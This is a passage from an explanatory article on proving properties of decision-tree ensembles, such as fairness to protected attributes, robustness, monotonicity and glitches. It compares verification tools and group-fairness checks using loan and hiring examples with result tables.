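The gap excludes borderline cases that may not matter much from the search, but it also weakens the proof. A model that passes at g = 0.15 may still approve a man at 55% and reject an otherwise identical woman at 45%. A lender that wants attribute independence as defined earlier has to set the gap to zero.

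### Combining boxes

Chen and colleagues work directly with the boxes instead of using equations. They draw a graph with a point for every leaf and a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. A region is then a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all linked to each other. Finding a region is like finding a group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other.

This version is easier because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. Each box covers an interval of values for each attribute. For any one attribute, the interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, and the values they share lie in all the other intervals too. Taking one such value for each attribute gives a point that lies in every box. Discs don't have this property, since three discs can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

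A program can therefore merge trees step by step. It lists the overlapping pairs of leaves from the first two trees, replaces each pair with its intersection, and treats the results as the leaves of a single tree. Merging all the trees produces the full list of regions, which is usually too long. But the program can stop early and add up the highest value in each merged group, because the ensemble's total can't exceed that sum. In the television ensemble, the highest values before merging are 1.2 and 10, which gives a limit of 11.2. Merging shows that leaves 1c and 2c don't overlap, which lowers the limit to 11.1.

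For local robustness, a limit like this is often enough. If no total near a rejected applicant can rise above zero, every neighbour is rejected too. On a 200-tree model that recognises handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues' method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with around ten minutes for the mixed-integer method. Their method could ignore every leaf whose box lay outside the image's neighbourhood. A check for attribute independence can't ignore leaves in this way because, according to Naik and colleagues, it has to search the entire input space.

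Devos and colleagues found that merging tends to stall because each round takes exponentially more computation than the one before, and much of that computation doesn't improve the limit. Their program, VERITAS, builds regions one leaf at a time and always continues with the most promising partial region. It scores a partial region by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest value still available in each remaining tree.

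To find the highest total in the television ensemble, VERITAS would first score leaves 1a to 1d. Leaf 1a overlaps with 2c, so its score is 0.1 + 10 = 10.1. Leaf 1b scores 11.1. Leaves 1c and 1d don't overlap with 2c, and they score 0 and 1.7. VERITAS then adds 2c to 1b, which gives a complete region with a total of 11.1. None of the other scores is higher, so this is the maximum, and the search ends after building two of the eleven regions.

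The scores are never too low, so the best one is an upper limit on the answer, even if the search stops early. VERITAS can also give less weight to the remaining trees, so that it finishes some regions sooner and provides a lower limit. Devos and colleagues tested it on thousands of randomly generated questions about ensembles of 25 to 500 trees, allowing 30 seconds per question. It found the exact answer three to five times as often as the merging method.

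To check fairness, VERITAS builds a region for each of two applicants, adding leaves to each in turn, and searches for the largest difference between their totals. If that difference is below 2δ, no pair can fall on opposite sides of the gap, and the property is proved for that gap. But a larger difference isn't necessarily a violation, because both applicants might be approved, one narrowly and one easily.

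### Using only yes-or-no variables

Ahmad and colleagues noticed that the problem is mostly logic. Arithmetic comes in only at the end, when the model adds up the leaf values. Their tool, SENSPB, therefore writes it as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are sums and inequalities over yes-or-no variables. The encoding has five parts:

1. For each applicant and each threshold, a variable records whether the attribute is below the threshold. If income is below 30, the variable for 50 must be yes too.
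2. The two applicants have the same variables for every unprotected attribute.
3. Each node of each tree has a variable for whether the applicant visits it. Every applicant visits the top node. From there, the result of each test determines which node comes next.
4. Each applicant reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. This already follows from the third part, but adding it can help the solver.
5. The values of the leaves reached must add up to at least δ for one applicant and at most −δ for the other.

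The solver needs whole numbers, so SENSPB multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor α and rounds them. It rounds up for the applicant whose total must be high and down for the one whose total must be low. This rounding can only make a violation easier to find, so if the solver finds none, the proof also holds for the original values.

A counterexample may fall short of the gap by at most (m + 1)/α for m trees. Ahmad and colleagues set α to ten times the number of trees, which limits the shortfall to little more than 0.1. Each total had to be about 0.62 from zero, so every pair that SENSPB reported in their experiments did receive opposite decisions.

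They tested each model's attributes one at a time, with a limit of one hour per attribute, and compared SENSPB with an ordinary SMT encoding of the same question. These are some of the average times in seconds:

| Model | Trees | Depth | Attributes | SENSPB | SMT encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 57.2 |
| Cod-RNA (genetics) | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 | 106 |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16.5 | timed out |
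| Higgs (particle physics) | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 | timed out |

Both columns used Z3, so the difference comes from how the problem was encoded. Depth seems to matter more than the number of trees, since the Higgs model has half as many trees as the synthetic one but took about seventy times as long. But the Higgs model also has more attributes, which could explain part of that gap. Even SENSPB timed out on some of the Higgs attributes.

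VERITAS took an average of 346 seconds on the Cod-RNA model and found nothing within an hour on the Higgs model. The comparison is a little unfair to VERITAS because it searched for the largest possible difference, while SENSPB could stop at the first violation.

### Ignoring leaves that cannot matter

Varshney and colleagues returned to the mixed-integer encoding, which in its plain form had been slower than SENSPB. Their main improvement uses the fact that many leaves are reached without testing the protected attribute. They call these leaves unaffected. In the variant of the loan tree that tests sex, the two leaves for long contracts are unaffected.

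If one applicant in a pair reaches an unaffected leaf, the other must reach it too, because they give the same answer to every test on the way. The leaf then adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out of the difference. The two totals have to differ by at least 2δ, and this whole difference must come from the affected leaves:

Σ over affected leaves of value × (leaf variable of applicant 1 − leaf variable of applicant 2) ≥ 2δ

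This condition follows from the others, so adding it doesn't change the set of solutions. But it has far fewer terms than the full totals, and the solver can use it to rule out cases with no solution early. Varshney and colleagues also have the solver maximize the difference, which steers it towards a violation if there is one.

They compared their tool, SViM, with SENSPB and the plain mixed-integer encoding on 1,290 questions about yes-or-no models, each with a one-hour limit. On the questions that took at least a second, SViM was on average about five times faster than SENSPB and eight times faster than the plain encoding. SViM never ran out of time, while SENSPB did 205 times and the plain encoding 153 times. SViM also handles models with more than two possible decisions, which SENSPB can't.

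None of the yes-or-no models tested had both 800 trees and a depth of eight, although the abstract gives SViM's reach as "up to 800 trees of depth 8". Those with 800 trees had an average depth of four or five and used German credit data, while those of depth eight had 60 trees. The questions used gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which presumably refer to the totals, since adding them to a probability of 0.5 would give 1 or more. If so, even the smallest gap counts only changes from 62% or more to 38% or less. The results still suggest that a lender with several hundred shallow trees can expect an answer within an hour, at least for violations of that size.

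SViM ran slightly faster when more attributes could change at once. It searches over the values of the attributes that the two applicants have in common, and allowing more attributes to change leaves fewer of these to search. Checking sex, race and age together may therefore be no harder than checking sex alone, and it also covers pairs who differ in all three.

### When independence fails for some applicants

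A solver that finds a violation returns one pair of applicants, who may not resemble any the bank will ever see. The bank still doesn't know whether sex affects the model's decisions for most of its customers. Calzavara and colleagues address this with a method that finds conditions under which the protected attribute never affects the decision.

An analysis first produces a list of boxes that together contain every applicant whose decision could change with the protected attribute, and possibly other applicants too. The program then looks for short conditions that keep an applicant out of every box.

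Their example has two attributes and two boxes. In the first box, x₁ is above 1 and at most 5, and x₂ is above 3 and at most 8. In the second, x₁ is above 4 and at most 7, and x₂ is above 2 and at most 6. The program first tries conditions on one attribute, taken from the edges of the boxes. Four of them avoid both boxes:

- x₁ ≤ 1
- x₁ > 7
- x₂ ≤ 2
- x₂ > 8

Other conditions avoid only one box. For example, x₁ > 5 avoids only the first. The program combines such conditions in pairs and tests each pair. "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6" avoids both boxes, and so does "x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 3". Together, these six conditions cover every applicant outside the two boxes.

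The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. But the program can stop after any round, and every condition it has found by then is still a valid guarantee, though it may have missed some applicants who needed a longer condition.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on random forests of depth-six trees, with sex as the protected attribute, and stopped after six rounds. They used US census records (Adult), records of German loan applicants (German) and health insurance records (Health). The table gives the share of people in the test data, and of randomly generated inputs, that none of the conditions covered.

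| Data | Trees | Test data not covered | Random inputs not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| Adult | 13 | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German | 5 | 23.0% | 37.1% |
| German | 13 | 41.5% | 57.1% |
| Health | 5 | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| Health | 13 | 2.0% | 25.9% |

For the census data, the guarantee covers over 99% of the people in the test set, even though the property fails or remains unproved for a sizeable part of the input space. The result for the loan applicants is much weaker and gets worse as the forest grows. These forests are also much smaller than the ensembles that SENSPB and SViM can handle, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a lender's real model.

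An applicant outside the conditions hasn't necessarily suffered discrimination, because the boxes from the first step may be too large. If the bank records sex as one of two values, it can settle any case by running the model again with the other value.

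## Can a model be trained so that its properties are easy to prove?

Some properties can be made easy to prove through training. The hardness results for ensembles concern arbitrary ensembles, but a lender can choose how to train its own. If the training program rejects trees that would break a property, or keeps the trees from interacting, a verifier can check the trees one at a time instead of searching through their combinations. These restrictions may make the model less accurate because they limit how it can fit the data.

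### Monotone constraints

Lenders can already require monotonicity with standard software. In XGBoost, this takes one extra setting, according to the documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*. For a model with two attributes, (1, −1) means that the output may never fall as the first attribute rises and may never rise as the second rises. A 0 leaves an attribute unconstrained. Many credit models predict the risk of default, so income would get −1. LightGBM, another popular program for boosted trees, has the same setting. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a comparison of constrained credit models, describes constraints on credit amounts, debt ratios and payment history as standard practice.

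A training program builds a tree by trying possible tests and keeping the one that most improves the fit. Under an increasing constraint on an attribute, it rejects any test on that attribute that would give the higher side a lower value. But tests further down the tree can still break the property. The first test in the loan tree separates short contracts from long ones, and it passes this check because the bank's customers with long contracts got larger loans. The violation appears only when the test on income creates leaf B, which gives a large loan for a short contract.

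Suppose a boosted tree with the same four leaves has to be increasing in contract length. After the first test, short contracts score 0.2 and long ones 0.6. The tests on income would then give 0.7 to leaf B (short contract, income of 30 or more), 0.5 to leaf C (long contract, income below 50) and 0.9 to leaf D (long contract, income of 50 or more). LightGBM has three methods for preventing the violation between B and C, which *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM*, an online explainer, compares:

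- The basic method takes the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.6. No leaf for short contracts may score above 0.4, so B gets 0.4.
- The intermediate method uses the lowest score that actually occurs among long contracts, so B can have 0.5.
- The advanced method also looks at the other attributes. If the program splits B again at an income of 50, the upper part competes only with D and can keep its 0.7.

LightGBM uses the basic method by default, although its documentation warns that this method "over-constrains the predictions". *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposed looser methods and tested them on the Adult census data. The best of these reduced the loss (the error that training tries to minimise) by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the best point in training, compared with the basic method.

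LightGBM can't apply this setting to an attribute whose values are categories, such as type of employment. It can also put a linear formula in each leaf instead of a number, but then it applies the constraint only to the tests and not to the formulas, so the model may break the property even though the user asked for it.

### Why the sum stays monotone

If no tree's output falls when income rises, the total can't fall either. For two applicants x and x′ who differ only in that x′ has the higher income, we have

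T₁(x) ≤ T₁(x′), …, Tₘ(x) ≤ Tₘ(x′)

and adding these inequalities gives c(x) ≤ c(x′). The sigmoid function and the cutoff at 0.5 preserve the order, so the decision is monotone too. Someone who doesn't want to rely on the training program can run the leaf-pair check on each tree separately. For a hundred trees of similar size, this takes about a hundred times as long as for one.

However, as with attribute independence, an ensemble can have the property even if some of its trees don't. Suppose one tree gives 0 for incomes below 30 and 1 for higher incomes, while another gives 0.2 and 0 for the same two ranges. The second tree's output falls, but the total still rises from 0.2 to 1. A constrained training program excludes such ensembles.

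### Weak, strong and group monotonicity

These constraints guarantee weak monotonicity, which applies when all other attributes stay equal. Strong monotonicity in a credit score, as with income, would stop the model from using any other attribute.

Sharma and Wehrheim also define group monotonicity, which covers several attributes at once. The weak version for income and contract length compares two applicants with the same number of children. If one has at least as high an income and at least as long a contract as the other, that applicant must get at least as large a loan. The loan tree fails this test because raising income from 30 to 40 and contract length from 9 to 10 turns a high loan into a medium one. A model that is weakly monotone in each attribute separately always passes, because raising the attributes one at a time never reduces the loan. Constraining a model to be monotone in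 income and in contract length therefore also covers applicants who differ in both.

The strong version lets the remaining attributes differ in any way. Suppose a model uses income, contract length and sex, and is strongly group monotone in the first two. A woman whose income and contract length are at least as great as a man's never gets a smaller loan, and the same holds with the sexes reversed. If the two applicants are equal in both attributes, they must get the same loan. The property therefore combines monotonicity in the permitted attributes with independence from the protected one.

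### Glitches

Monotonicity isn't right for every attribute. A lender might prefer applicants with two credit cards to those with none or with ten. Even then, it probably wouldn't want the decision to flip back and forth over a tiny range. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call such a flip a glitch. In their example, a college rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

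Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in attribute i, which rises from each to the next. The output at x is either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ)

so it is larger when the jumps are bigger or the range is narrower. If we count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, both jumps in the college example are 1 and the range is 0.1, which gives a magnitude of 10. A model that is monotone in an attribute has no glitches in it.

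Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four tests deep. Their tool, VIKRITI, encodes three copies of the ensemble as equations for a mixed-integer solver. It found glitches in almost every model they examined and usually finished within about an hour and a half for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees. In one model that estimated how likely a breast lump was to be malignant, the estimate dropped sharply and then jumped back up as a measure of dents in the cell boundaries rose slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed this was an anomaly.

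Glitches are much rarer than violations of local robustness, many of which are harmless. Chandra and colleagues call a robustness violation "anticipated" if the training data near that point contain both answers. In one model, 2,341 of the 2,352 violations they found were anticipated, and there were no glitches around the same test points. But in another model, 137 of 258 violations were unanticipated and there were only 34 glitches, so a search for glitches alone would have missed most of the unanticipated violations.

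They suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, as leaf B did in the loan tree, but they haven't tested this. They also leave open how to train a model without glitches when monotonicity would be too strict.

### Keeping thresholds apart

A different restriction makes local robustness easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) shows why the check is otherwise hard, using an example of three trees that vote on an input and test the same attribute at 10, 12 and 17. Suppose the attribute's value is 11 and may change by up to 2. Lowering it to 9 changes the first tree's vote, and raising it to 13 changes the second tree's vote. No single value changes both, so the majority stays the same, but checking the trees separately would not reveal this.

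The conflict arises because 10 and 12 are close together. A value that can change by at most k in either direction stays within a range of width 2k. An ensemble is *large-spread* if any two thresholds for the same attribute in different trees are more than 2k apart. Changing one attribute by at most k can then affect at most one tree. Changes that alter the outputs of different trees therefore involve different attributes, so we can always combine them.

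When distance is measured as the largest change in any attribute, robustness can be checked by counting the trees whose votes small changes can flip. Suppose four of five trees vote to approve an applicant. If small changes can flip only one of the four, at most two trees will vote to refuse, so the approval is robust. If they can flip two, making both changes together gives three votes to refuse, and the applicant is refused. The check takes time proportional to N + m log m for m trees with N nodes in total, and it also works for other distances, such as the sum of all changes.

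This restriction also limits glitches. When a single attribute rises within a range no wider than 2k, only one tree's output can change, so any glitch that narrow must come from a single tree. A program could find all such glitches by checking each tree separately.

To train such an ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues start with an ordinary random forest that has more trees than they need. They pick one tree at random, then repeatedly add the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest attributes. Selecting trees this way wasn't enough, because trees tend to reuse the most informative attributes, often with the same thresholds, and any two trees in their forests conflicted. The program therefore also moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, and discards the new tree if conflicts remain after a set number of rounds. For larger ensembles, it helps to divide the attributes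 into groups and train some of the trees on each group.

They compared their verifier, CARVE, with SILVA, which accepts any tree ensemble. Each checked about 4,200 images of handwritten digits on a model of 101 trees, CARVE on a large-spread model and SILVA on an ordinary forest. CARVE took 129 seconds and settled every case. SILVA took 14,448 seconds, about four hours, and left 190 images undecided. Most of these remained undecided even with ten minutes per image.

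### Spreading the thresholds of boosted trees

In a boosted ensemble, trees contribute numbers instead of votes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the check is still easy if distance is measured as the largest change in any attribute. For each tree, the verifier finds the reachable leaf that would shift the total furthest towards the opposite decision, then adds up these shifts. Suppose a refused applicant has a total of −0.8 and the largest shifts in the three trees are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The total can rise to −0.2 at most, which is still negative, so the refusal is robust.

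In an ordinary ensemble, such a sum is only an upper bound, because the best leaves might not overlap. In a large-spread ensemble, the sum is exact, and the verifier can compute it in time proportional to the number of nodes.

If the limit applies to the sum of all changes, a larger change for one tree leaves less for the others. Reaching one leaf might give a gain of 0.1 for a change of 1, while reaching another gives 0.6 for a change of 5. Calzavara and colleagues use subset sum to prove that finding the best selection of leaves is then NP-hard. But if the distances have few digits, a program can solve the problem with a table, as with the subset-sum ensembles described earlier.

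A modified version of LightGBM trains these models. Whenever a tree uses a threshold, the program bars later trees from using thresholds too close to it. On 500 images of clothing, the verifier for these models took 4 seconds, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. In one test on handwritten digits, however, SILVA was faster, taking 1 second compared with the verifier's 13.

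### Training for fairness

Another approach is to reward fairness during training without guaranteeing it. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) introduces a method of this kind called FATT, which keeps a population of 32 trees, swaps branches between them at random, and grows or prunes them. It scores each tree on a weighted sum of its accuracy and the share of people in the training data for whom SILVA can prove that the tree's treatment is fair.

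A tree treats a person fairly if everyone similar to that person gets the same decision. Ranzato and colleagues used several definitions of similarity. One lets protected attributes such as sex or race change freely, another lets some numerical attributes change slightly (by up to about four years for age in the Adult data), and a third allows both. These are the average shares of people treated fairly, across five data sets:

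| What may change | Random forest | FATT tree |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | 65.1% | 100.0% |
| Numerical attributes, slightly | 58.5% | 90.6% |
| Both | 46.7% | 90.6% |

Any model that doesn't use the protected attributes scores 100% on the first row, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Ranzato and colleagues didn't include such a model for comparison. The gain for numerical attributes is harder to achieve. Part of the gain seems to come from smaller trees. When Ranzato and colleagues trained ordinary trees with FATT's depth and leaf-size settings, the share treated fairly under the third definition rose from 52% to 70%.

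The results cover only the people in the test data. But FATT produces single trees averaging 43 leaves, so a lender could check attribute independence for every possible applicant by comparing pairs of leaves.

### How much accuracy is lost?

A model restricted by any of these methods may predict less well, so the table compares accuracy on test data. The large-spread results are for the largest changes tested, with distance measured as the largest change in any attribute.

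| Restriction | Data | Ordinary model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-spread, voting | Handwritten digits | 99% | 99% |
| Large-spread, voting | Clothing | 96% | 92% |
| Large-spread, voting | Web spam | 94% | 85% |
| Large-spread, voting | Malware | 98% | 88% |
| Large-spread, boosted | Handwritten digits | 99% | 99% |
| Large-spread, boosted | Clothing | 97% | 97% |
| Large-spread, boosted | Web spam | 99% | 99% |
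| FATT | Adult (census) | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| FATT | German (credit) | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| FATT | Health (insurance) | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The objection clearly holds for malware, where the error rate rose from 2% to 12%, but the share of files that the model classified both correctly and robustly also rose, from 78% to 88%. That may be worthwhile if attackers are likely to disguise their files. Otherwise, the ordinary model is better.

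The web spam results suggest that much of the loss comes from the training method. The voting ensemble lost nine points and the boosted one lost none, even though the boosted one had to tolerate slightly larger changes. One likely reason is that the voting method moves thresholds after training, whereas the boosted method rules out unavailable thresholds during training and can use others instead. Calzavara and colleagues also point out that each boosted tree can make up for weaknesses in the earlier ones. With other distances, the boosted ensembles lost up to three points.

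It is unclear whether lenders would do as well, because these data sets have between 254 and 784 attributes. Suppose a lender has only 20 attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, and wants its decisions to stay the same when attributes change by up to 0.05. Thresholds on the same attribute in different trees must then be more than 0.1 apart, so only about ten trees can use each attribute. In an ensemble of 100 trees, each tree could use about two attributes on average.

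According to the XGBoost documentation, monotone constraints can even improve predictions when there is good reason to believe the true relationship is monotone. The constraint then mostly stops the model from fitting noise. But if the true relationship goes up and down, as in the documentation's simulated data, the constrained model misses that pattern.

Some of the accuracy lost in fair training may come from deliberately excluding useful information. In the health data, for example, the fairness requirement forbids the model from using age group to predict mortality. The German credit result is more worrying. The FATT tree has only two leaves and classified 144 of the 200 people in the test data correctly (72%). Giving everyone a good credit rating would have been right for 142 of them and perfectly fair by the same definition.

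## Can a model that ignores a protected attribute still be unfair to a group?

A model that ignores a protected attribute can still be unfair to a group if fairness means similar approval rates across groups. A proof of attribute independence shows that the model makes the same decision for applicants who are identical except for the protected attribute. But real groups usually differ in other ways, such as income, and a model that uses income can approve one group less often without ever reading the protected attribute.

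The loan tree reads no protected attribute. It refuses only applicants whose contract length is below 10 and whose income is below 30. Suppose the applicants come from two invented groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length below 10 | 20% | 60% |
| Income below 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Both (no loan) | 6% | 30% |
| Medium or high loan | 94% | 70% |

The third row is the product of the first two, assuming contract length and income are independent within each group. Group B's approval rate is about 0.74 times group A's. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) quotes a 1978 US guideline on hiring, under which a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

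### Proxies

The gap arises because both inputs are proxies, meaning permitted inputs that are correlated with a protected attribute. If the two groups are the same size, group B makes up 75% of applicants with short contracts, about 63% of those with low incomes, and 83% of those with both. The tree refuses exactly the applicants with both, so group B's share of refusals is higher than it would be if the tree used either input alone.

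Models that combine many attributes can be unfair to a group in less obvious ways, even when they ignore the protected attribute. Hurlin and colleagues describe research by Fuster and others on US mortgages, in which machine learning widened the gap between the interest rates of White and Asian borrowers and those of Black and Hispanic borrowers. One explanation is "triangulation", where a flexible model partly reconstructs a borrower's group from combinations of permitted attributes.

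We can estimate how much each proxy matters by changing one at a time. If group B had group A's contract lengths but kept its own incomes, the tree would approve 90% of its members. If it had group A's incomes but kept its own contract lengths, the tree would approve 82%. Contract length therefore accounts for more of the gap. But this doesn't settle whether the bank should stop using contract length, because an attribute can be both a proxy and a good predictor of repayment.

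### Why the proof needs a model of the applicants

These approval rates depend on the applicants as well as the tree. If the two groups had the same incomes and contract lengths, the tree would approve them equally often. Group fairness therefore depends on the model and its applicants together, so a verifier needs a description of both. The description of the applicants, called a population model, gives the probability of each kind of application, including how the other attributes vary with the protected one.

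A common form of the property is

P(approved | group B) / P(approved | group A) > 1 − ε

where ε is the shortfall that the lender is willing to accept. With ε = 0.2, this is close to the four-fifths guideline, and the loan tree fails.

Counting approvals in a lender's own records describes only those applicants. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) envisages a government agency publishing a population model, perhaps based on census data, that organisations would have to check their decision programs against.

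For the loan tree, the approval rate is just the sum of the probabilities of the leaf boxes that grant loans. This calculation becomes harder if the attributes depend on one another, or if the model's decision boundary is slanted, as when it compares income with debt.

### Bounding approval rates with FairSquare

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, a verifier for such cases. The paper's example is a hiring program that reads an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where 1 is best, but not their ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose experience minus college rank is above −5.

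In the population model, experience follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. College rank has mean 25 and standard deviation 10, but the model adds 5 to the rank of every minority applicant. With these numbers, the program hires about 19% of majority applicants and 9% of minority applicants.

FairSquare doesn't need the exact rates to reject the program. It uses a constraint solver to find boxes of applicants:

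1. The solver finds a box in which every applicant belongs to the chosen group and gets hired.
2. FairSquare computes the probability of that box and adds it to a running total.
3. It forbids any overlap with the boxes found so far, and repeats.

The probability of a box is easy to compute because the population model draws its random values independently. If Fᵢ(z) is the probability that value i is at most z, a box running from lᵢ to uᵢ in each value has probability

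(F₁(u₁) − F₁(l₁)) × … × (Fₙ(uₙ) − Fₙ(lₙ))

The running total never exceeds the true probability, so it is a lower bound. Doing the same for everyone outside the region and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper bound. FairSquare stops once the bounds show that the ratio is above or below 1 − ε. Filling a slanted region completely may take infinitely many boxes, but a few large ones are often enough. FairSquare is sound, and it is complete unless the true ratio is exactly at the threshold.

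In the hiring example, the upper bound fell below 0.9, which proved the program unfair for ε = 0.1. Albarghouthi and colleagues then multiplied experience by five in the formula, and FairSquare proved the new version fair. But they left the cutoff at −5, so the new version hires about 87% of majority applicants and 82% of minority applicants. It passes partly because it hires most applicants in both groups, and the proof does not show whether the people hired can do the job.

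Drews (2020), in *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*, reports tests on models that predict high or low income from the Adult census data. The question was whether women would receive a "high" prediction at least 0.85 times as often as men. Each model was checked against three populations. In one, all attributes were independent. In another, a Bayesian network (a set of probabilities that describes how attributes depend on one another) included the correlations found in the data. The last added a constraint between two of the attributes. These are the results for the decision trees:

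| Tree | Independent attributes | Bayesian network | Network with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tests | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 14 tests | fair | fair | fair |
| 16 tests | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 44 tests | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 16 tests, adjusted for women | fair | fair | fair |

None of the four original trees uses sex. They all pass when attributes are independent, because the attributes they do use then have the same distribution in both groups. With realistic correlations, three of the four fail.

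The adjusted tree gives women a 15% chance of having a "low" decision reversed. This change achieved group fairness in all three populations but lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. It also violates attribute independence, because the tree now treats a woman differently from an otherwise identical man.

FairSquare settled 32 of 39 problems within its time limits, proving fairness in 21 and unfairness in 11. The problems included decision trees, linear classifiers and tiny neural networks. The smallest tree took under two seconds with independent attributes, while the largest took almost twelve minutes with the most complicated population. When FairSquare ran out of time, its bounds could be too wide to be useful. For one linear classifier with six inputs, they placed the ratio between 0.02 and 35.

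A faster alternative is to estimate the rates by drawing random applicants from the population model. VeriFair, described in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), does this until the chance of a wrong answer is below a chosen limit, whereas FairSquare has no such chance of error.

### Computing approval rates with Justicia

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) turns the calculation into a logic problem with probabilities. Its example is a tree that decides who can get health insurance. The tree uses fitness and income, each scaled from 0 to 1, and does not use age. Applicants with fitness of at least 0.61 need an income of at least 0.29, and everyone else needs an income of at least 0.69.

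Justicia represents each test as a yes-or-no variable and estimates from data how often the answer is yes in each age group. Among people under 40, 82% pass the fitness test, 88% pass the lower income test and 1% pass the higher one. The approval rate is therefore

0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.72

For people aged 40 and over, it is only 0.18, mainly because almost none pass the fitness test. A solver for *stochastic satisfiability*, which computes the probability that randomly chosen values satisfy a formula, does the same for larger models.

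Justicia checked a decision tree trained on the Adult data in 0.2 seconds, while VeriFair took nearly five minutes and FairSquare didn't finish in fifteen. Justicia can also combine protected attributes. When Ghosh and colleagues divided people in the Adult data by race, sex and age instead of race alone, the number of groups rose from 5 to 40, and the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest fell from about 0.9 to 0.3. A check on race alone would therefore have missed most of the disparity.

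They also tested reweighing, which tries to remove bias by giving some training records more weight than others. For race in the Adult data, it raised the ratio from 0.23 to 0.85 in a logistic regression model but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.60 in a decision tree. A lender that uses such a method still has to check the resulting model.

Justicia is fast partly because it assumes the tests are independent within each group, unless the user adds a constraint, such as that anyone who passes the higher income test also passes the lower one. A faster version searches for the most and least favoured groups without listing them all. As Ghosh and colleagues describe it, this version uses the same probabilities for every group, so it can't detect proxies. For a tree that doesn't read age, it would find no difference between the age groups.

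### When the population model is wrong

This kind of mistake can hide the unfairness entirely. In the insurance example, using the same probabilities for both age groups gives each an approval rate of 43%, so the tree looks perfectly fair. Ghosh and colleagues report that FairSquare and VeriFair both compute a ratio of 0.99 for this tree, when the true value is 0.26. They treat this as the tools' inaccuracy, but any correct tool would return about 0.99 if its population model left out the link between age and the other attributes, and FairSquare handled such a link in the hiring example.

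Correlations *within* a group matter too. In group B, 60% of applicants have short contracts and 50% have low incomes, but the share with both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so the approval rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. For group A, it could be from 80% to 100%. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's could therefore be as low as 0.5, or high enough to favour group B.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a limit on the error from estimating probabilities with a finite number of records. With enough records, the computed ratio is very likely to be close to the true one. But this assumes the records come from the same population as future applicants. A lender's applicants can change when it advertises somewhere new or the economy weakens.

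For example, suppose only 40% of group B had short contracts when the bank did its proof. The tree would have approved 80% of the group, and the ratio of 0.85 would have passed the four-fifths test. If the share with short contracts later rises to 60%, the same tree fails the test. The original proof is still correct, but only for the old population. A proof of attribute independence still holds after such a shift because it covers every possible applicant, however common each kind is.

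One remedy is to prove the property for a range of populations. With the other figures unchanged, the loan tree passes the four-fifths test as long as fewer than about 49.6% of group B have short contracts. The bank can monitor that share and repeat the check before the share reaches the limit.

### Testing real borrowers instead

Hurlin and colleagues run statistical tests on credit records instead of using population models. They assume that a scoring model is fair, and reject that assumption if the difference between groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

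One study applied its fairness tests to the treatment of men and women in a database of retail borrowers. Models that used gender as an input failed, while most of those that didn't passed under every definition of fairness tried. Some highly flexible models still failed without gender as an input. The outcome also depended strongly on the training settings, so of two models trained on the same data without gender, one could pass and the other fail.

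Passing such a test is much weaker evidence of fairness than a proof. The loan tree's underlying approval rates are 94% for group A and 70% for group B, but in a sample of ten applicants from each group, it might approve nine from A and seven from B. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the test wouldn't reject fairness. However, the test uses real borrowers and so reflects the correlations in their data, while a verifier's proof may apply only to an assumed population that doesn't match any real one.

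Hurlin and colleagues also look for the attributes that make a model fail the fairness test. Some of these were only weakly correlated with gender, so a search for strong correlations would have missed them. They *neutralise* an attribute by giving every applicant the same value for it, without retraining the model. Neutralising one attribute was sometimes enough for the model to pass the test with about the same accuracy as before.

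The result depends on which value the bank uses. If it treats every contract length as 5, the loan tree refuses everyone with an income below 30. The tree approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, and the ratio falls slightly, to 0.71. If the bank uses 10 instead, the tree approves everyone.

### Which definition should count?

People who agree on all these numbers may still disagree about whether the loan tree is fair. One view is that a model should treat similar people alike. Attribute independence is a narrow version of this view. Broader versions require someone to choose a measure of how similar two applicants are. The main objection to attribute independence is that it accepts any outcome that proxies produce.

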